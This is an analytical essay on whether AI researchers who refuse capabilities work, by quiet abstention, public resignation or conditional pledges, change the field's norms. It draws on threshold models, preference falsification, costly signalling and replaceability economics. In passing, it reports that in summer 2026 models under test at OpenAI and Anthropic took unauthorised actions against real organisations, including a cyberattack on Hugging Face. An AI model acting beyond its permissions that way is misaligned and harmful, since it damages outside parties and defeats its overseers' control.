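# Refusing to work on AI capabilities: does it change what researchers consider acceptable?

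## What counts as refusal, and what would count as a change of norm

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) decline, for reasons of conscience or risk, to do work that makes AI more powerful. A student may quietly pick another field, or an engineer may resign and publish the reasons. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune. On 25 September, Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind, where his team was developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and explained his reasons on his blog. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he conceded there that ceasing to help speed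 up AI would have a very small effect, though not zero.

The norm would have changed if AI researchers had come to regard building more powerful systems as something a decent colleague does not do. Millions of people read Coxon, but that is weak evidence that any researcher now holds this view. To look for such a change, we need to settle what the refusers are refusing, what a norm is, and what traces a new norm would leave.

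### Capabilities research and its disputed border

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. It includes training a larger model and designing a chip that runs the model at lower cost. People who do this work do not always see it as capabilities research. Ten months before he resigned, O'Callahan (2025) wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that his job was "quite far removed from AI capability improvements" and gave this as a reason to stay. When he left, he still described his role as improving tools for chip designers. He now plans to study how AI agents debug software and whether better tools could help them debug more effectively, which might itself count as capabilities research.

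Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they do. This definition depends on a project's purpose, while the definition of capabilities research depends on its effect, so a single project can satisfy both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that RLHF makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

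Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends that decision against the charge that the research did more harm than good. One critic in the comments credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimates that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. A reply accepts that ChatGPT may have attracted that much, compares it with the $200 to $500 billion going into AI overall, and guesses that a 2 to 5 per cent increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by a week or two. They disagree about how much this safety work advanced capabilities. Two researchers who had both sworn off capabilities work in 2017 could therefore have applied the same principle in good faith and made opposite decisions about joining Christiano's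 project.

Ngo gives three reasons why sorting research into safety and capabilities fails in general. Good research tends to have unforeseen effects. Researchers who disagree about where the danger lies also disagree about which effects are bad. And most machine-learning research is neither safety nor capabilities work in any interesting sense, because it improves performance on some narrow task and doesn't generalise. He proposes a spectrum instead. One end is engineering to improve average performance, with scaling up models as the typical case, and the other is research into how a system's cognition works and how it might fail in the worst case.

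Measurement doesn't clearly separate safety work from capabilities work either. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single "capabilities score" drawn from ordinary benchmarks. It concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability and the computing power used in training. The correlation was strong for tests of truthfulness and weak for tests of bias. This does not prove that work on truthfulness makes models more capable, but it does mean that a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and that a researcher who moves to a safety team may have trouble showing that the move changed anything.

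One participant in *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, calls the distinction between the two "not fuzzy at all". This commenter reserves the word "alignment" for methods that would still work once AI systems had become much more capable than people, a standard that would exclude much of what companies call safety work. A line this strict is usable, but a norm needs a line that most colleagues recognise, and they do not recognise this one. I suspect part of the heat in this dispute comes from moral judgement. TW123, a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who argue over the two labels are often really asking whether somebody is a good person for doing the research.

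### The forms that refusal takes

A refusal here means a researcher's decision, on grounds of conscience or risk, not to do work that they could do. This excludes people who failed to get the job and people who turned it down because they were bored. In practice, motives are often mixed. Irpan (2024) wound down his robotics projects at Google DeepMind and moved to the company's AI safety team, and his account begins with "boring personal reasons", which were that he wanted a change after eight years on one team.

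Quiet abstention is refusing without colleagues or the public learning why. Public objection is refusing or criticizing and telling others why, whether in a meeting, a review, a paper, a letter or the press. The main forms of refusal vary in how public they are.

| Form of refusal | Who usually learns of it | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Not entering the field | Friends, perhaps a supervisor | Silent; there is no employer to notice |
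| Declining to review a paper | An editor or conference chair | Nearly silent; a refusal on principle looks like a full diary |
| Declining a project, or changing team | A manager and close colleagues | Mostly silent, unless the person writes about it |
| Withholding results | Co-authors | The results stay hidden, but the author can announce the policy |
| Resigning | The whole team | The act is visible; the reason may not be |

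Withholding results differs from other kinds of refusal because it consists of keeping quiet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, kept some of its research secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities. Ngo cites that reason, so outsiders knew that the institute was withholding research and why, though they didn't know what the research was.

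A resignation can also move along the scale when the person later explains it publicly. Bilal Chughtai, a researcher at Google DeepMind, left in the summer of 2026 and said publicly in August that he had done so because he feared too little time remained to prevent AI from doing harm, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Until then, an outsider would have counted his departure as ordinary staff turnover. O'Callahan, by contrast, emailed his reasons to his colleagues and published them almost immediately afterward.

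People can also object without refusing any work. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the companies that train the most capable AI models signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Signing did not require anyone to stop work. After Coxon's post, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of his account while remaining in their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Coxon as calling on other staff to rethink their work, but the passage quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) urges them to "call for different conditions", which they can do without leaving.

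### Norms, and two effects that resemble them

A research norm is a rule of conduct that researchers follow because they believe that their peers follow it and expect them to do the same. This definition draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who defines social norms in terms of two kinds of belief in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). An empirical expectation is a person's belief that most people in their group follow the rule. A normative expectation is their belief that most people in the group think they should follow it, and that some may hold it against them if they don't. On Bicchieri's account, a norm exists when enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it on the condition that they hold both beliefs. They follow it when they actually hold them.

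O'Callahan told his colleagues that ignoring the effects of his work was not what a follower of Jesus should do. A conviction like that does not depend on what anyone else does, so in Bicchieri's terms he was acting on a personal moral rule. His refusal could still help establish a norm because, unlike quietly never applying to Google, it showed colleagues that at least one person does refuse and thinks others should consider it.

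Private doubt is not a norm either. In the autumn of 2025, O'Callahan spent three weeks visiting Google DeepMind offices and asking people what they thought about the dangers of AI. He writes that they generally doubted human-level AI would be good for humanity and were easy to talk to, but that nobody raised the subject unprompted. He wished that everyone knew where everyone else stood. This is one man's account of people he chose to talk to, so I would not treat it as a survey. If it is roughly right, though, the staff already had doubts but did not know that their colleagues shared them, which theorists call pluralistic ignorance. Several told him that they would quit if Google offered erotic chat, but the risk of human extinction was apparently not enough to make them leave.

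A refusal can also have two other effects, and people often mistake them for a change of norm.

The most obvious effect of refusal is that less labour goes into capabilities work. According to Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), O'Callahan thought that millions of people contribute to speeding up AI and that his own absence would matter only slightly, though some of his skills are rare. Researchers who leave may also take their labour to another company. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, describes how Anthropic began when employees worried about safety left OpenAI, and it later became a frontier company too.

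A change in policy, such as a company suspending a training run or a government passing a law, can leave researchers' views of acceptable work unchanged. By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after models under test broke into outside systems. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Managers can restart training they have suspended, and staff can return to work without having changed their minds about anything. If some of them hesitated to return because of what their colleagues would think, that would be evidence of a norm.

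### What a changed norm would look like

One sign of a change in norms would be researchers leaving details that make models cheaper or stronger out of their papers, and saying that they had done so. A fall in the number of papers would prove little, because companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly because he was frustrated by obstacles to publishing (Willison, 2025). Someone who counted only papers could easily mistake such obstacles for restraint.

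A change of norm would be easier to see in peer review. Reviewers would reject sound papers, or ask for cuts, because the results advance AI capabilities, and editors would treat this as a normal objection.

If the norm had changed, people would turn down well-paid jobs on capabilities teams, and employers would have to offer more pay to fill them. Refusals by people with no strong private objection would be especially good evidence. Someone who thinks the work is fine but declines it because friends would disapprove is following a norm, while a convinced objector would have declined anyway.

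The most direct evidence would be what researchers say about colleagues who take capabilities jobs, whether they think less of them, and whether the people who take those jobs apologise for the move or announce it with pride. This may vary by group, since a norm can hold among the regulars of an internet forum but not among their coworkers. To measure a norm, an interviewer has to ask people what they do and approve of, and also what they believe their colleagues do and approve of. A survey that asks only about private opinion leaves out the beliefs about other people on which Bicchieri's definition rests.

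### Why the evidence is hard to read

Silent refusals leave almost no record. Nobody keeps a list of the students who chose another subject or the engineers who ignored a recruiter's email, so any collection of known cases is weighted heavily towards resignations, especially public ones. Even a public account may rest on private conversations. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee who objected to the company's dealings with immigration and military agencies, reports that its author asked many senior people to act and that nearly all declined. Readers cannot check those conversations or learn what the people who declined thought they were being asked to do.

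People who refuse also differ from people who stay. O'Callahan heard that some of the strongest critics had already left Google DeepMind before his tour, which would make the remaining staff look more comfortable with the work even if no one had changed their mind. Money can also affect who leaves. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he still held equity in OpenAI. A colleague with the same fears but no such equity might have stayed and kept quiet, and an observer would then attribute the difference to conviction when it was partly financial.

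The hardest problem is that one alarming event can cause both a refusal and the change that seems to result from it. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real organisations, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Employees signed the July letter after the first reports of such actions. Coxon cited the incidents when he explained his departure. The companies had paused some training before his post, so he cannot have caused those pauses. Days after the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves models. Coxon's resignation may have influenced the company, but the timing fits equally well if the incidents influenced both men.

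Public attention is just as hard to attribute. Jan Leike made a similar complaint about safety when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his resignation drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg explains Coxon's far greater reach mostly by timing, since a large part of the American public had turned against new data centres by September 2026. He adds that when a warning spreads because others are already repeating it, there can seem to be more agreement than exists.

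Even when several people resign close together, one resignation may not have prompted another. O'Callahan left seventeen days after Coxon that September, but he says he had picked the date some time before, because he was going backpacking with friends on the Monday.

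## Models of how one refusal can spread

O'Callahan had picked his leaving date before Coxon's post appeared. Another engineer with the same worries might have been waiting for someone else to go first. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behaviour can depend less on what its members want on average than on exactly how their thresholds are distributed.

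### One different person in a hundred

Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and any other choice between two options whose costs or benefits depend on how many others choose the same way. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs for them. It is lower for people who believe strongly in the cause and higher for people who risk more by joining. He expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than tenured teachers, because being one of only a few strikers is riskier when your job is insecure.

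In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 researchers, managers want everyone to work on making the next model more capable. Each researcher has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must decline before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 declines whatever anyone else does. The researcher with threshold 1 sees this and declines too, the researcher with threshold 2 declines after seeing both refusals, and so on until all 100 have declined.

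If the researcher with threshold 1 takes on a mortgage and will now refuse only after two colleagues have, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The first researcher still declines, but she remains the only one because nobody will follow a single refuser. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing his first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker", although the two crowds differed only by a small change in one person's threshold.

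Let r(t) be the share of the group that has refused by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current share refuses in the next round, so r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of participants rises gradually to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25. Granovetter found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump.

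*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which every member of a group has a threshold of 1. Each would act if one other person did, but nobody goes first, so nothing happens. The Google DeepMind staff whom O'Callahan met, who had doubts but never raised them unprompted, may have been in a similar position.

Chance alone could therefore make laboratories behave differently. Suppose that thresholds across a whole profession are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and that each laboratory hires 100 people at random. By Granovetter's arithmetic, 37 per cent of laboratories would have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent would have exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half would end up with at most one person refusing, even though all the laboratories hired from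 the same profession.

This sensitivity comes partly from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3 per cent, and could change their minds afterwards. In groups of 100 near Granovetter's critical point, when people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the small errors, participation reached 100 per cent within about 25 rounds. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. Many research teams are closer to ten people than to a hundred, so a team's response to its first refuser may still depend heavily on who happens to be on it. The simulation also fits turning down a project, which someone can do on impulse and reverse a month later, better than it fits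 resigning, which people rarely do by mistake.

How far a refusal spreads also depends on whether people look at the number of colleagues who refuse or the proportion. A researcher who wants to see five colleagues refuse needs five whatever the company's size, but one who wants to see 5 per cent needs five in a laboratory of 100 and 250 in a company of 5,000. A single famous resignation may satisfy some people who look at the number, but hardly any who look at the proportion.

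The other is friendship. Granovetter considers someone who will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted. Only 48 have, but she knows 20 people in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined in. If each friend counts double, she sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins. A refusal explained over lunch might therefore have more influence than one read about online. But friendship does not reliably help a refusal spread. In Granovetter's simulations, it rarely raised the stalled crowd above five or ten participants. Under most of the conditions he tried, the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have joined usually ended with only one participant.

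### What silence hides

All of this assumes that people can see when someone acts and understand the act as a refusal. Granovetter notes that if people keep their decisions private, many thresholds may already have been passed without those people knowing it. Suppose the first researcher in the laboratory of 100 refuses by asking her manager for a change of team, and the manager tells nobody why. The colleague with threshold 1 still counts zero refusals. The colleague would also count zero if she had refused by never entering the field.

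A chain like this one can easily break even if each refusal has only a small chance of going unrecognised. Suppose colleagues have a 90 per cent chance of noticing each refusal and recognising it for what it is. The chance that they recognise all of the first ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chain would break within the first ten refusals in roughly two laboratories out of three.

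In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asks why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He separates a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the one they express. In his model, people choose what to express by adding the reputation a position earns them to the integrity they keep by saying what they believe. The reputational reward for taking a side grows with the number of people already on it.

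In an AI company, the reputational side would include promotion and the good opinion of colleagues, and the integrity side would include the discomfort of building something one thinks is dangerous. People in Kuran's model assume that their own choice will not affect the outcome. The replacement argument, which holds that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work, rests on the same assumption. Some people in the model speak out anyway, because keeping quiet would compromise their integrity too much.

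One of Kuran's examples has a tipping point at 20 per cent. If people expect less than a fifth of the population to side with the opposition, its support falls back to nothing, and if they expect more, it grows until everyone has switched. Because the outcome depends on the share that people expect, news that many others have been hiding their views can be enough to start the movement. Kuran weights the shares by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and presumably a senior researcher counts for more than an intern.

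One refusal does not always lead to others. In another of Kuran's examples, private opinion is less favourable to the opposition and opponents gain less by speaking out, so no change in expectations, however large, can start a revolution. He also argues that a shift in private opinion can help create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one variant, a fifth of the population wholeheartedly wants change, yet everyone still supports the government in public. Similarly, persuading more researchers in private, one at a time, that their work is dangerous might not change how a laboratory behaves.

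A refusal with a stated reason can change expectations because it shows colleagues what at least one of them thinks and gives those who agree an easy occasion to say so. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) isolates the first effect in a model of insurgency, where a vanguard acts in public before the rest of the population decides whether to mobilise. He assumes that the early act cannot serve as a rallying point, so it can influence people only by conveying information. If refusals work in the same way, a resignation by someone everyone expected to resign should have little effect. Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's account, but colleagues could probably have guessed that safety researchers were worried, and they would have learned more if someone who trains the models had said the same thing.

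People draw conclusions from their colleagues' silence, which is one way pluralistic ignorance can arise. O'Callahan seems to have met it at Google DeepMind, and psychologists have studied it since the 1920s. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of that research, describes an early survey of White fraternity members at an American university. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out, because those in favour thought they were outnumbered. Outside the study of prejudice, *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that most students believe their peers are more comfortable with drinking on campus than they are themselves.

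People in this position know that they are only acting calm, but they assume that everyone else's calm is real. A confused student who stays silent in a lecture attributes their own silence to fear of embarrassment, but assumes that the other silent students understand the material. People also overestimate how clearly they express gentle disapproval. The review cites evidence that managers overrate the clarity of their negative feedback but not of their positive feedback. A researcher who sighs at a planning meeting, or asks to move teams "for a change", may believe that everyone understood the objection.

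Over time, the mistaken belief can become true. The review describes people who followed a supposed norm insincerely and later came to believe in it. If new staff at an AI company take their colleagues' silence for approval and adjust their own views to match, those who quietly declined to work on capabilities will have helped strengthen a norm they did not want to support.

Public objection can also mislead. The most visible members of a group are often unrepresentative. A study of Vassar College in the early 1970s found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. A few prominent resignations could similarly persuade researchers that their profession has turned against capabilities work when it has not.

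### What a sacrifice tells colleagues

Colleagues who hear an objection have to judge whether it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it. Let c be the pay and status an objector loses by refusing, r the credit or attention the refusal brings, and v the value a sincere objector places on not doing the work. A sincere objector refuses when v + r is greater than c, while someone who only wants attention refuses when r alone is greater than c. A refusal therefore distinguishes the two when c is greater than r but less than v + r.

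Coxon gave up Anthropic shares, so c was large. The OpenAI shares he kept softened the loss, and his post drew wide attention, so r was not zero. A colleague judging his sincerity has to estimate all of this. An engineer who gives up the same money without telling anyone bears the full cost but sends no signal, because to others the move looks like a change of job.

Even colleagues who are sure that a refuser is sincere can regard the decision as a personal quirk, and they are more likely to do so when his reason rests on a belief they do not share. O'Callahan's appeal to what a follower of Jesus should do may have moved Christian colleagues and left others thinking that the question did not concern them. Colleagues can also see a refusal as personal when the refuser's circumstances explain it, for example if he is already rich or was tired of the job. A refusal is harder to dismiss when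 the refuser is otherwise much like his colleagues and gives a reason that would apply equally to them.

A refusal that involves a large personal sacrifice shows that the refuser is serious, but it also reminds other researchers what they could lose by refusing. If a researcher's threshold for refusing is high because she fears for her career, watching a respected colleague lose his career will not lower it.

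The three models give different predictions depending on what a person does and who knows about it.

| Model | Quiet abstention | Refusal with a public reason | Public objection without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Counts only for colleagues who see it and recognise it | Adds one refuser to the count; spreads if someone's threshold is low enough | Adds nothing to the count of refusers |
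| Hidden opinion | Colleagues go on underestimating the amount of doubt | Raises their estimate, and can start a bandwagon if many were hiding the same view | Raises their estimate too, and more people can afford to do it |
| Costly signals | Nobody sees the price, so it proves nothing | Shows sincerity if the price exceeds the reward | Shows little unless speaking is itself risky |

The models differ most on the last column, which describes the employees' letter of July 2026. The letter showed each signatory that more than a thousand others were willing to sign a statement of concern about the pace of AI, but it added no refusers. It may be enough to change behaviour if people held back because they did not know that their colleagues shared their doubts. If they knew and kept working because they had too much to lose by stopping, the letter does not remove that obstacle.

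### Promises to stop together

A conditional pledge, "I stop if N others stop", is meant for people who are willing to refuse but not to refuse alone. In the second laboratory, where the refusal stalled after one person, the two researchers with threshold 2 were each waiting for one more colleague. If they agree to decline on the same day, each of them sees two others refuse, the first researcher and the other new one. Three people have then refused, so the researcher with threshold 3 joins them, and the rest of the laboratory follows as in the original example. The difficulty for the two researchers is finding each other without revealing to everyone else that they are thinking about refusing.

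In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a way to do this for the whole industry. The first step is a survey asking employees of frontier companies whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what stands in the way. The second is a secure website where they could promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier company signed the same statement. The author left both numbers open.

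Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, joining an unauthorised walkout, or turning up and working only on safety. People would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret unless enough people signed to trigger the pledge, but it would show running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A", so that pledgers could see the threshold approaching and prepare.

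The author's provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because each company must reach N signatures, the most reluctant workforce determines whether the condition is met. If each company independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that all seven did. Dropping the Chinese companies would improve the odds, but the author is unsure whether Western researchers would still take part. One commenter objected that a year's pause would need people from xAI, because the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders.

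The author does not know how to solve the practical problem of verification. The site must confirm that a signatory works at, say, OpenAI, without alerting OpenAI or leaving a record that could leak. The author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without some risk. People with low thresholds might accept that risk, but the pledge is meant for people with high thresholds.

Another difficulty is that employers could retaliate by dismissing people who walked out against their wishes. Even if their jobs were safe, some researchers could not afford several months without pay. Those on visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs, and holders of the H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, according to a talent tracker that the author cites, although some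 have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as professional risks. A pledge makes it harder for an employer to single out one person, because others are acting too, but it does not give visa holders more time to find a sponsor.

The proposed condition also counts signatures, while someone with a high threshold may want to see colleagues actually stop work. Once the site published the names, employers could approach signatories one by one with offers or warnings, and each signatory would have to guess how many others would keep their pledges. People could withdraw a pledge if their circumstances changed, which is humane but makes the count less dependable.

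The author argues that the totals would be worth having even if the pledge never took effect, because a willingness to make a personal sacrifice is a stronger statement than a signature on an open letter. This is doubtful when N is high, because a researcher who thinks the condition will never be met risks little by signing in secret, and the signature is then weaker evidence of a willingness to sacrifice. A low total could also do harm. If "Org. A" showed 27 names from a staff of thousands, its employees might conclude that almost nobody shared their doubts, when many had been afraid to trust the website. The author thinks such a failure would at least help the case for government regulation, by showing that researchers are reluctant to act, but it could also leave the researchers more isolated than before.

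The commenter who brought up xAI also questioned whether a walkout would slow AI much. If progress depends mainly on model size, training data quality and other resources, a company with enough computing power can manage without many of its researchers. The author replied that, by general consensus, companies still need them, but conceded that the period in which researchers can have a major impact may be ending. Even a walkout that didn't delay AI could change what researchers expect of each other, although fewer would join if they thought it pointless.

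### What the models take for granted

In a threshold model, people respond to each other. Granovetter borrows a counterexample from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, as each would have done alone. AI researchers may likewise have been responding to the incidents of summer 2026 rather than to each other.

The basic model also assumes that someone who joins has no reason to drop out as the numbers grow. Granovetter allows for exceptions, such as a cautious rioter who joins once half the crowd has joined but leaves when 90 per cent have, for fear of reprisals. Similarly, if many researchers refused to work on AI capabilities, employers would probably pay those still doing it more, and some early refusers might go back.

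Thresholds are hard to measure before anyone acts. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people acted, but Granovetter admits that this is circular. He describes David Dozier's attempt to test the model with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, though Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. To forecast refusals at an AI company, someone would need to know characteristics of its staff that explain at least about half of the variation in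 their thresholds. Experiments with committed minorities, small groups that keep to a new practice whatever the majority does, avoid part of this problem because the experimenter decides who acts first.

Kuran's theory is harder still to test, since the opinions that matter are by definition the ones people hide. A laboratory where no one objects publicly may be full of secret objectors or of contented staff, and outsiders can't tell which. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the theory with a computer simulation of a population, which required making the theory more precise. Such work can show which conditions make a cascade more likely, but not which of those conditions hold at Anthropic or Google. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, which discusses the use of these models to explain the Arab Spring, Slee (2012) observes that one event can come to nothing while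 an identical one sets off a cascade. Because the models allow for both outcomes, they are easy to fit to events once they are over.

Even if all 100 researchers in the laboratory stopped work, their norm might not have changed. Granovetter stresses that a threshold describes only what a person will do, not what that person thinks is right. His example is a group of delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed in the 1960s. Most of them did not think it right to break the law, and did not particularly want to, but each joined in because he would have lost status among the others by holding back. Matza learned this by asking them. Anyone who had only watched them would have concluded that they approved of stealing cars.

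## Whether someone else does the work, and what a group loses when objectors leave

A researcher with private doubts can justify carrying on by saying that somebody else will do the work anyway. This is a more respectable reason than the fear of losing status that led Matza's delinquents to join in. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find a job. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there, and the post will go to another young chemist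 who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

The older man is making the replacement argument, which runs as follows:

1. If George refuses, the laboratory will hire somebody else.
2. That person will do the work at least as well and as soon as George would.
3. George's refusal will have no further effect, for instance on what other chemists are willing to do.
4. George should judge his choice only by the difference it makes to what happens.
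5. So George has no reason to refuse.

### How much labour one refusal removes

In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours apologised for how the organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had sometimes presented the replaceability argument. It had used a simple version as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. Todd wrote that the argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Someone whose work does great harm still makes a large difference if half of that harm would have happened anyway.

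80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* tries to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one more person offers to work in an industry. The same calculation in reverse shows how many jobs disappear when one person withdraws.

Suppose an industry employs L researchers and one of them leaves. Employers compete for the rest, and pay rises by a small fraction x. The higher pay attracts sLx new researchers, where s is the elasticity of labour supply (the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1 per cent). Employers also cut dLx posts, where d is the size of the elasticity of labour demand (the percentage by which they cut jobs when pay rises by 1 per cent). Pay stops rising when the new recruits and the cut posts add up to the one researcher who left, so sLx + dLx = 1. Employment therefore falls by dLx = d/(s + d).

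The elasticities in this table are illustrative.

| Labour market | s | d | Fall in employment when one person withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can easily move in from other jobs | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Scarce specialists | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Scarce specialists whom employers can hardly do without | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| A fixed number of places and a queue of applicants | Any | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary software engineers probably resemble the people in the top row, since they can move to an AI company from a bank or a games studio when it offers more money. Higher salaries cannot quickly produce more people who know how to train a frontier model, so for them s is low and about two-thirds of the gap stays open. But employers also find these people hard to do without, according to the 80,000 Hours analysis, and may keep raising pay until someone accepts. That lowers d and brings the loss back down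 to a third.

A student who turns down a funded doctoral place may not reduce the number of researchers at all, because the next applicant takes the place. If the same student refused after the doctorate, once they had skills that few others have, the field could lose much of one researcher's work. Never entering the field, the quietest form of refusal, may therefore reduce the supply of labour least.

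Good estimates for a single occupation are rare. The 80,000 Hours analysis cites two studies of how readily nurses come to a particular hospital when it pays more. One estimated the elasticity at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If d were 1, the loss would range from 0.21 to 0.91 of a worker.

One person's refusal can matter even if employers ignore most individual refusals. Suppose a company changes its plans only when it is ten people short. Nine refusals in ten then make no difference, but the tenth leads the company to cancel a whole team. Someone who can't tell which refusal theirs will be should expect it to have a tenth of the effect of ten refusals.

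Ben Kuhn observes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms have no fixed number of jobs to fill. He says that Jane Street, a trading firm, hires as many qualified people as it can find. When someone turns down such a firm, it ends up with one fewer employee. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF, replied in the comments that as people leave a field, firms gradually accept candidates they would once have rejected, even though each firm still believes it is hiring everyone who is good enough.

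Counting jobs also leaves out how well people do them. Todd notes that a company's first choice is often much better than its second. Suppose a company has a 75 per cent chance of replacing a refuser, and the replacement gets 80 per cent as much done. The company can expect to recover 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the lost work, so its expected loss is 0.4 of a researcher's work, compared with 0.25 if the replacement were equally good. If the replacement would otherwise have gone into safety research, that field loses her work too.

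The formula can mislead in the opposite direction when an employer can buy computing time instead of hiring a researcher. In that case d is very high, and one resignation reduces employment by almost one person, but the research continues.

Even 0.67 of a researcher is very little in an industry that employs thousands, as O'Callahan recognised when he left. The exceptions are people whose ideas many others depend on.

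### What happened when leading scientists died

The effect of a refuser's departure is hard to isolate, because refusers choose when to leave and whatever drove them out may also affect the colleagues who stay. Sudden deaths largely avoid this problem. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. After a star's death, collaborators published 5 to 8 per cent fewer papers on average, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted.

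If a star had 50 collaborators, a loss on that scale would equal the output of 2.5 to 4 researchers, on top of the star's own. The older chemist leaves out such losses because he considers only the work the missing person would have done.

The losses depended more on closeness in ideas than on physical or social closeness. Azoulay told MIT News that he and his co-authors think stars keep supplying a field with fresh ideas. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* is consistent with this, since it found that collaborators' networks developed the same way whether the star had died or was still active. Collaborators may have easily found new co-authors without finding an equally good source of ideas.

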